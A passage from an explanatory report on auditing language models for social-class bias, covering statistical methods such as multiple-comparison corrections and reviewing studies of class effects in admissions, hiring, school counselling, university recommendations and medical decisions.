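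Finding a significant class gap in one group but not in another doesn't show that the groups differ. For example, the gap might be 4 points for men, with an interval of 1 to 7, and 2 points for women, with an interval of −1 to 5. Only the men's gap is significant, but the difference between the two gaps is 2 points, with an interval of about −2 to 6. That interval includes zero, so the data don't show that class matters more for men.

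Vohra and Ravikiran's main question was of this kind. They asked whether Black-named applicants did better when the models rated applications one at a time than when they ranked four together. The estimated difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17. They note that this range includes a reversal as large as the one reported before, so they rely on the more precise equivalence tests instead.

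### Correcting for many comparisons

An audit with five signals, two genders and several jobs can easily produce 20 comparisons. If the model has no bias and the comparisons are independent, at least one will be significant at the 5 percent level about 64 percent of the time.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models for racial bias, so a gap counted as significant only if its p-value was below 0.05 ÷ 14, or about 0.0036. The gaps for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast were significant at the 5 percent level but not after the correction. Holm's method limits the chance of any false positive just as well and is never less powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

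The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient than methods that guard against any false alarm. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that the auditor reports as significant. With m tests, the auditor finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k ÷ m, then reports that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant.

Suppose an auditor tests the five pairs of signals from the Chicago example separately and gets these p-values:

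| Signal | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Father's occupation | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Sailing or bowling | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Opera or baseball | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| Classical or country | 0.041 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Skiing or fishing | 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Four of the five are significant without correction. One remains significant after Bonferroni correction, two after Holm and three after Benjamini-Hochberg. Holm's method is the better choice for claiming that a model's response to a particular signal is illegal, because a false alarm there is serious. Benjamini-Hochberg is usually enough for deciding which signals to investigate further.

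Correcting for multiple tests also raises the number of cases needed. With five tests and a Bonferroni correction, detecting a 3-point gap for one signal takes about 1,290 pairs instead of 870. An auditor can avoid much of this increase by naming one main comparison in advance, such as the average class gap across all signals, and testing it at the full 5 percent level. Vohra and Ravikiran did this for the contrast between ratings and rankings, and corrected 36 other planned comparisons together.

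### Opposite effects that cancel out

An overall average can hide gaps in particular jobs, as it did for race in the pymetrics records. Reporting each job separately reveals these gaps, but no breakdown of this kind will reveal a class gap whose direction varies unpredictably from résumé to résumé.

The number of split pairs gives a first indication of bias, but McNemar's test detects only an imbalance in which name those pairs favour. In Gao and colleagues' data, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b split on 2,803 of 24,024 pairs, but 1,382 favoured the white name and 1,421 the Black name, so there was no clear gap. Google's Gemma-4-31B split on only 547 pairs, but 354 favoured the Black name and 193 the white name, which produced a clear gap of 0.67 percentage points.

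*PowerBench* (2026), a test of bias in how models respond to requests that would shift power, deals with this by reporting both a signed measure, in which biases in opposite directions cancel, and an unsigned one. For a class audit, the unsigned measure could be the share of split pairs or the average absolute score difference. Either will be above zero for a model whose answers vary slightly from run to run, even if it ignores class, so the auditor needs a baseline.

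*Bias in the Tails* made such a comparison for race and gender. In one test, GPT-4o-mini rated candidates from 1 to 10 after reading only the evaluative sentence of a summary written by another model. The average ratings did not differ significantly between eight groups of names. But in 14 percent of the sets of eight summaries of the same résumé, the highest and lowest ratings differed by at least 2 points, compared with 5.4 percent when the model read the résumé itself. The researchers also generated each summary twice with the same name. In 72 to 88 percent of the cases where changing the name altered the wording unusually strongly, the wording was also unstable when the name stayed the same, so the model was apparently inconsistent on most of those résumés regardless of the name.

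In a class audit, the best comparison is a neutral swap, such as one ordinary running club for another, made in the same place as the class signal. Suppose 1,000 sailing-and-bowling pairs produce 100 split decisions in each direction, or 200 in total, and the neutral swap on the same résumés produces 150. The average class gap is zero, but the class signal splits 50 more pairs per 1,000 than an irrelevant change does. If the neutral swap also produced 200 splits, there would be no sign of a hidden class effect, though the firm would have learned that its tool's decisions differ in one pair in five after an irrelevant change.

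## What audits of language models have found about class

Audits of language models have found class effects in both directions. Small models acting as admissions officers strongly favoured applicants whose parents had no degree. Models acting as school counsellors gave low-income students less ambitious guidance, at least when the prompt gave no other information about the students. Elite Chilean surnames made almost no difference to scores. In medicine, models recommended fewer advanced tests for poorer patients in one study and more brain scans in another.

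### University admissions

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025), in *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, used about 5 million prompts to test how models choose between university applicants. They generated 30,000 fictional American applicants from published statistics, so richer applicants tended to have higher test scores and more activities. Each profile listed grades, a score on the SAT entrance test, activities, leadership roles and awards, along with four signals of class: ZIP code, public or private school, eligibility for a fee waiver, and first-generation status.

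Four small open models played the role of an admissions committee member at each of 60 real universities and answered "admit" or "reject". Llama 3.1 rejected nearly every applicant, so the main results cover the other three. The table gives odds ratios from prompts that stated only a range for the university's acceptance rate. An odds ratio of 2 means a feature doubles the odds of admission (the chance of admission divided by the chance of rejection) when the other features in the table stay the same.

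| Feature | Gemma 2 | Mistral | Qwen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation status | 1.89 | 5.75 | 10.30 |
| Fee waiver | 2.25 | 2.04 | 1.86 |
| ZIP code one fifth higher in income | 1.06 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Public instead of private school | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Academic record one fifth higher | 2.73 | 2.94 | 2.45 |

For an applicant with a 10 percent chance of admission, first-generation status would raise that chance to 17 percent in Gemma 2, 39 percent in Mistral and 53 percent in Qwen 2. In Qwen 2, it helped an applicant as much as moving up 2.6 quintiles in the academic ranking. Universities typically say that they consider first-generation status but rate grades as important or very important, so an effect this large is hard to reconcile with their policies.

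Strong applicants from privileged families did badly as a result. When the prompt gave the exact acceptance rate of a highly selective university, Gemma 2 admitted 27 percent of the poorest fifth of applicants in the top academic band, but fewer than 7 percent of the richest fifth in that band. The exact rate also raised Gemma 2's odds ratio for a fee waiver to 4.15, the highest for any model in the full results. The paper's text includes a figure of 5.87, which doesn't appear in those results.

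The models favoured applicants whose profile directly stated a disadvantage. ZIP code and school type had much smaller effects, which favoured applicants from richer areas and private schools. In Qwen 2, moving from the poorest fifth of ZIP codes to the richest would raise a 10 percent chance of admission to about 13 percent.

The small preference for richer areas may reflect differences in academic records rather than class. The applicants were not matched pairs, and the analysis adjusted only for which fifth of the academic ranking each one was in. Within a fifth, richer applicants probably still had slightly better records, because the researchers had linked test scores to income. The same flaw would make the preference for first-generation applicants look smaller than it was, so it can't explain that preference.

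The models may also not have associated ZIP codes with class. A small model may not have learned which of thousands of ZIP codes are rich, and the prompt included an instruction to use only explicitly stated information. Without a manipulation check, the weak effect of ZIP codes doesn't show that the models identified an applicant's area as poor and ignored that.

### Does written reasoning strengthen the preference?

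Nghiem and colleagues also repeated a tenth of the decisions with a request for a short explanation first. Their abstract says that this amplified the preference for poorer applicants, but a later section says that it generally weakened it. The odds ratios are mixed:

| Model | First-generation, decision only | First-generation, with explanation | Fee waiver, decision only | Fee waiver, with explanation |
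|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 1.89 | 1.38 | 2.25 | 3.67 |
| Mistral | 5.75 | 3.54 | 2.04 | 1.70 |
| Qwen 2 | 10.30 | 7.22 | 1.86 | 2.10 |

The effect of first-generation status fell in all three models, while the effect of a fee waiver rose in two of them. The abstract may refer to the models' written explanations, since these often included hardship as a reason to admit an applicant with a weak record. Explanations also changed more rejections into admissions among poorer applicants. But neither finding shows that the overall effect of class grew, and the odds ratios are a better measure of that.

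The explanations help show what the models were responding to. GPT-4o-mini classified 60,000 of them and found that 66.8 percent mentioned first-generation status and only 5.1 percent mentioned ZIP code. By its count, about 46 percent of the explanations for applicants who were not first-generation cited this as a negative, which goes beyond making an allowance for disadvantage. However, an explanation may not reveal the real cause of a decision, and the models were small ones from 2024.

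### Surnames and hiring

The Chilean surname study by Abdullah X tested eight newer models with a much less direct signal. Its 8,256 responses covered both the association tests described earlier and decisions about academic places, professional jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. The main test used 192 invented profiles, each in three otherwise identical versions with an elite surname, a common surname or no name.

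For five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, the gap between elite and common surnames was small enough to pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.10 standard deviations. Their estimated gaps ranged from −0.021 to +0.031 standard deviations. GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano did not pass. Both estimates slightly favoured common surnames, but the interval for Nano, from about 7 points in favour of common surnames to 4 points in favour of elite ones, was too wide to conclude much about that model.

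Llama 4 Maverick favoured elite surnames by 0.146 points, which was statistically significant before any correction for testing eight models. GPT-5.4 Mini had a larger estimate, 1.4 points, but its scores also varied far more, with a standard deviation of about 28 points compared with about 1.5 for Llama. In standard deviations, Llama's gap was 0.095, the largest of the eight. This result justifies retesting Llama but is not strong evidence of bias.

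The study mainly concludes that a model's strong association between surnames and status doesn't predict unequal treatment. Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of that association and unequal treatment was 0.20. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the result doesn't rule out a strong relationship. Individual models are better evidence for the conclusion, especially Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had the strongest association but gave the two groups almost identical scores.

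The task may have made equal treatment unusually easy. The main prompts specified how much weight to give each of four kinds of relevant evidence, so a model could calculate a score. Gemini's scores had a rank correlation of 0.996 with the correct ones. Recruiters seldom give a model such exact instructions. A smaller test without the weights also found no clear gap between elite and common surnames, which partly eases this concern.

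Averaging the four tasks could also hide opposite effects. For example, an elite surname might help a job applicant but hurt someone seeking legal aid. No single task showed a clear gap after correction for multiple tests, but each task used only some of the 192 profiles.

Abdullah X planned to repeat the prompts, try them in an English-language setting and compare two providers of the same model. He ran none of these checks because the plan allowed them only if spending was below $6.75, and it had reached $7.10. The study has a single author, and nobody seems to have replicated it yet. A replication would be cheap, since the code and responses are public and the accepted responses cost about $3.

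There is little other evidence on class in hiring. SocioEval asked models to choose between people from named classes but gave no qualifications, and the audits of university prestige tested a credential along with class. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) has a similar problem, because a degree is both a qualification and a sign of class. In Singapore, *Small Changes, Big Impact* included activities such as sailing but used them to signal ethnicity and gender.

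*Beyond Outcome Gaps* comes closer to a class audit of hiring because it puts upper-, middle- and lower-class hobbies on résumés. However, some of its lower-class hobbies would count against any applicant. No audit seems to have used well-tested class signals and realistic résumés to repeat the American law firm experiment on language models.

### Advice to students

In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) tested how sociodemographic labels affect the advice models give about students. They wrote 900 short descriptions of American school students and made 15 versions of each. One version said just "a student", and the other 14 each used a label such as "low-income", "working-class" or "affluent". Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, played an experienced school counsellor and answered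 three multiple-choice questions about each version, for a total of 243,000 answers.

The descriptions ranged from a bare statement that the student was being assessed to a summary with grades, attendance and activities. When the models had only the class label, their ratings differed widely by class. On a four-point scale for planning life after school, they rated low-income students 0.59 points below the unlabelled student and affluent students 0.39 points above, a gap of 0.98 points. The gap for university counselling was 0.89 points.

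Most of this difference disappeared when the models had more information about the student. Across the class labels, the average deviation from the unlabelled student fell from 0.31 points with no other information to 0.08 with average grades and attendance. This suggests that the models were mainly using class to infer missing facts.

Some of the questions also asked the model to guess. The score for university counselling averaged three answers: what the counsellor would recommend, how much potential the student had, and what kind of career was likely. A model might predict that low-income students are less likely to enter a profession, which is true on average, and still encourage them to apply to good universities. The averages don't show how much of the gap came from the recommendation. Separate results for each question would distinguish a model's associations from its advice.

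"First-generation" students did slightly better than unlabelled ones. At parent conferences, for instance, their ratings were 0.42 points higher when the model had no other information. This may not be the same preference that Nghiem and colleagues found, because the counselling study groups the label with "immigrant family", and the models could have taken it to mean the child of immigrants. A clearer label would be "the first in the family to attend university".

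The six models also differed considerably, so their average is a poor guide to any one of them. GPT-5.2 treated most groups much like the unlabelled student, with a statistically significant difference only for working-class students. Grok 4.1 Fast had the largest penalties for low-income and working-class students and the largest advantage for affluent ones. DeepSeek Reasoner treated affluent and middle-class students less favourably than the other models did.

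In *Where Should I Study?* (Shailya, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), three small open models recommended universities for a master's degree. Each prompt gave the student's gender, one of 40 nationalities, and a high-, moderate- or low-class "financial background", and asked for three universities where the student had a good chance of acceptance. The researchers ran each prompt ten times and scored the universities' prestige from 0 (unranked or near the bottom of a world ranking) to 1 (the top):

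| Financial background | Gemma | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Moderate | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Low | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

All three models recommended less prestigious universities to poorer students. Mistral's drop of 0.39 was equivalent to about 470 places in the ranking, though some of it may come from recommending unranked universities. Llama's drop was equivalent to about 130 places and Gemma's to about 120.

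Part of this may be sensible advice, since a student who mentions money may want somewhere affordable and prestigious universities often charge more. But the prompt asked where the student was likely to be accepted, not what they could afford. Shailya and colleagues also point out that many institutions offer scholarships, which a good adviser would mention before ruling those institutions out. The published results by class cover only prompts without an academic record, so they don't show whether excellent grades would have narrowed the gap.

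### Medical care

The largest medical audit gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, describing each patient in 32 different ways, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, a summary from Mount Sinai, the hospital system where several of the researchers work. The models produced about 1.7 million answers. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that models recommended CT or MRI scans far more often for patients labelled high-income than for those labelled low-income. These differences did not match what doctors would recommend. The difference in imaging remained after correction for multiple tests, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026).

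An earlier version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), gives more detail about each model. It used 500 invented cases and 23 patient descriptions, and scored recommended tests from 0 for none to 3 for advanced imaging such as a CT scan. In Qwen-2-72B, the model with the largest reported income effect, the label "high-income" raised the average score by 0.22 points, equivalent to moving 22 of every 100 patients up one level. With all nine models combined, high-income patients got significantly more testing than unlabelled ones, and low-income patients got significantly less.

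The income effect was not universal, since only four of the nine models showed a significant difference in testing for any group. The researchers ran each prompt once and tried only one wording. They also compared the groups as if each contained different patients, although every group had the same cases. This probably made small differences harder to detect.

Labels had a larger effect on mental health recommendations. In one example, a 40-year-old had vomiting and diarrhoea and looked weak. At least five of the nine models recommended a mental health assessment when the patient was described as unemployed or homeless, but not when the description had no label. Two doctors who reviewed cases of this kind found no clinical reason for an assessment.

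Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*. Ten models answered questions about 100 invented cases of digestive problems, each in 34 versions. The odds of a mental health referral were 1.49 times as high for low-income patients, and 1.48 times as high for unemployed patients, as for unlabelled ones. If the models referred 20 percent of unlabelled patients, they would refer about 27 percent of low-income ones.

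It is hard to say whether that is worse care. Poverty raises the risk of depression, and stress can aggravate digestive problems, so some patients might benefit from a referral. Others might have a physical illness wrongly attributed to stress. An audit would need cases with a known correct answer to tell these apart.

*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan, on 19 cases, using every combination of patient sex, ethnicity, education, income and health insurance. Because income and insurance varied independently, their effects could be measured separately. The models referred uninsured patients to another hospital or clinic 4.5 percentage points more often than insured patients, and low-income patients 0.8 points more often than high-income patients. Income did not significantly affect recommendations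 for advanced imaging.

The insurance result is fairly convincing, because it was significant in 16 of the 19 cases, though it came mainly from Qwen. The income result is much weaker. The 45,600 answers came from only 19 cases, and the analysis treated repeated answers about the same case as independent. A gap of 0.8 points could easily depend on which cases the researchers chose. Liu and colleagues suggest that the referrals might amount to refusing treatment to patients who can't pay, but a referral could also send someone to a cheaper hospital.

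For one patient with panic attacks, the three models included the correct diagnosis in their top three 53.3 percent of the time when the patient had only a primary education, and 31.8 percent of the time when the patient had a degree. The models may have been more likely to suggest a psychological cause when the patient was less educated, as they were for poorer patients in the American-style cases, but here a psychological cause was correct. A single case can't establish the pattern, but it shows why more mental health referrals aren't always a mistake.

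A newer study found some opposite effects. Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, gave twelve models 100 invented emergency cases in 34 versions and repeated every request ten times. The models recommended brain imaging 4.0 percentage points more often for low-income patients than for unlabelled ones. They referred homeless patients for mental health care 7.7 points less often, whereas homelessness had increased such referrals in the two earlier studies.

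Omar and Klang worked on all three studies, which used similar labels and compared each group with an unlabelled patient, so a difference in basic method is unlikely to explain the reversal. But the medical problem and the models both changed. Poorer people have more strokes, and dizziness can be a symptom of one, so the models may have treated low income as a reason to scan. That reason would not apply to most digestive complaints.

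### Why the results disagree

The audits differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can suggest explanations but not prove them. This table shows how the models in each audit treated people with a lower-class label or signal.

| Audit | Signal | Other information | Result for the lower-class person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nghiem and colleagues | First-generation status, fee waiver | Grades, test scores, activities | Much more likely to be admitted |
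| Nghiem and colleagues | ZIP code, school type | The same | Slightly less likely to be admitted |
| Abdullah X | Surname | Four kinds of evidence, with weights | No clear difference |
| Adamczyk and colleagues | Class label | None | Less ambitious guidance |
| Adamczyk and colleagues | Class label | Grades and attendance | Small differences |
| Shailya and colleagues | Financial background | Nationality and gender | Less prestigious universities |
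| Omar and colleagues | Income label | Full medical case | Fewer advanced tests |
| Levartovsky and colleagues | Income label | Full medical case | More mental health referrals |
| Liu and colleagues | Income label | Full medical case | Slightly more referrals elsewhere |
| Tessler and colleagues | Income label | Full medical case | More brain imaging |

Two audits directly varied the amount of other information and found that it matters. Class gaps in school counselling shrank when the models were given students' grades. A model with those grades has less need to infer them from family income. Differences between patients with dizziness also shrank when the symptoms pointed to a clearer diagnosis.

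More information doesn't always remove the gap, though. The admissions models were given grades, test scores and activities, and still strongly favoured first-generation applicants. They may have treated a disadvantaged background as a reason to admit someone, as many American universities do, rather than as a clue to missing information. If so, much of the preference would remain even with better evidence of ability. The explanations that cited hardship fit this account, but Nghiem and colleagues did not test it by adding or removing evidence.

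Direct labels seem to have larger effects than indirect signals. In the admissions study, a fee waiver mattered far more than a poor ZIP code, and in the Chilean study, surnames hardly mattered. But a fee waiver is more reliable evidence of low income than an address is, and the Chilean study used different models, in a different country, with detailed scoring rules. None of these audits tested an indirect signal when the model had little other information, and the counselling results suggest a gap would be most likely in that situation. It is too early to conclude that models ignore surnames, hobbies and addresses.

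The direction of class bias probably depends on the task. An admissions officer may give credit for overcoming hardship, a careers adviser may try to predict what usually happens to people from a similar background, and a doctor may consider what a patient can afford or which illnesses are more common among the poor. The same association between low income and disadvantage could therefore help someone in one task and hurt them in another. To test this, an auditor would have to present the same people's profiles to the same models in more than one task.

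A model's age may also affect its class bias, but the class audits can't show how, because none ran the same test on successive versions of one model. The admissions and university recommendation studies used small models from 2024 or earlier, and the Chilean study used models from 2025 and 2026. Gao and colleagues found that racial gaps in hiring reversed between GPT-3.5-turbo and later models, so a reversal for class is conceivable. They also found that models which favoured white names tended to favour men's names, which suggests that a common cause, such as later training, affects how a model treats several groups. However, the counselling study found large differences between models of about the same age. None of the class audits covers the strongest models available in December 2026.

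One experiment could separate several of these explanations. An auditor could take 1,000 university applications and make two matched pairs from each, one that differs in the fee waiver and one that differs in the ZIP code. Each pair would appear both with and without grades and test scores. The auditor would ask the same model in one request whether to admit the applicant and in another how selective a university to recommend. That makes eight comparisons and 16,000 requests per model.

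If the model infers ability from class, the gaps should shrink when grades are included. If it gives credit for hardship, the fee waiver should help in admissions even when the record is complete. If the direction of the effect depends on the task, the same fee waiver should help in admissions but lead to less ambitious recommendations. Running the experiment on an older and a newer version of the model would show whether these effects have changed.
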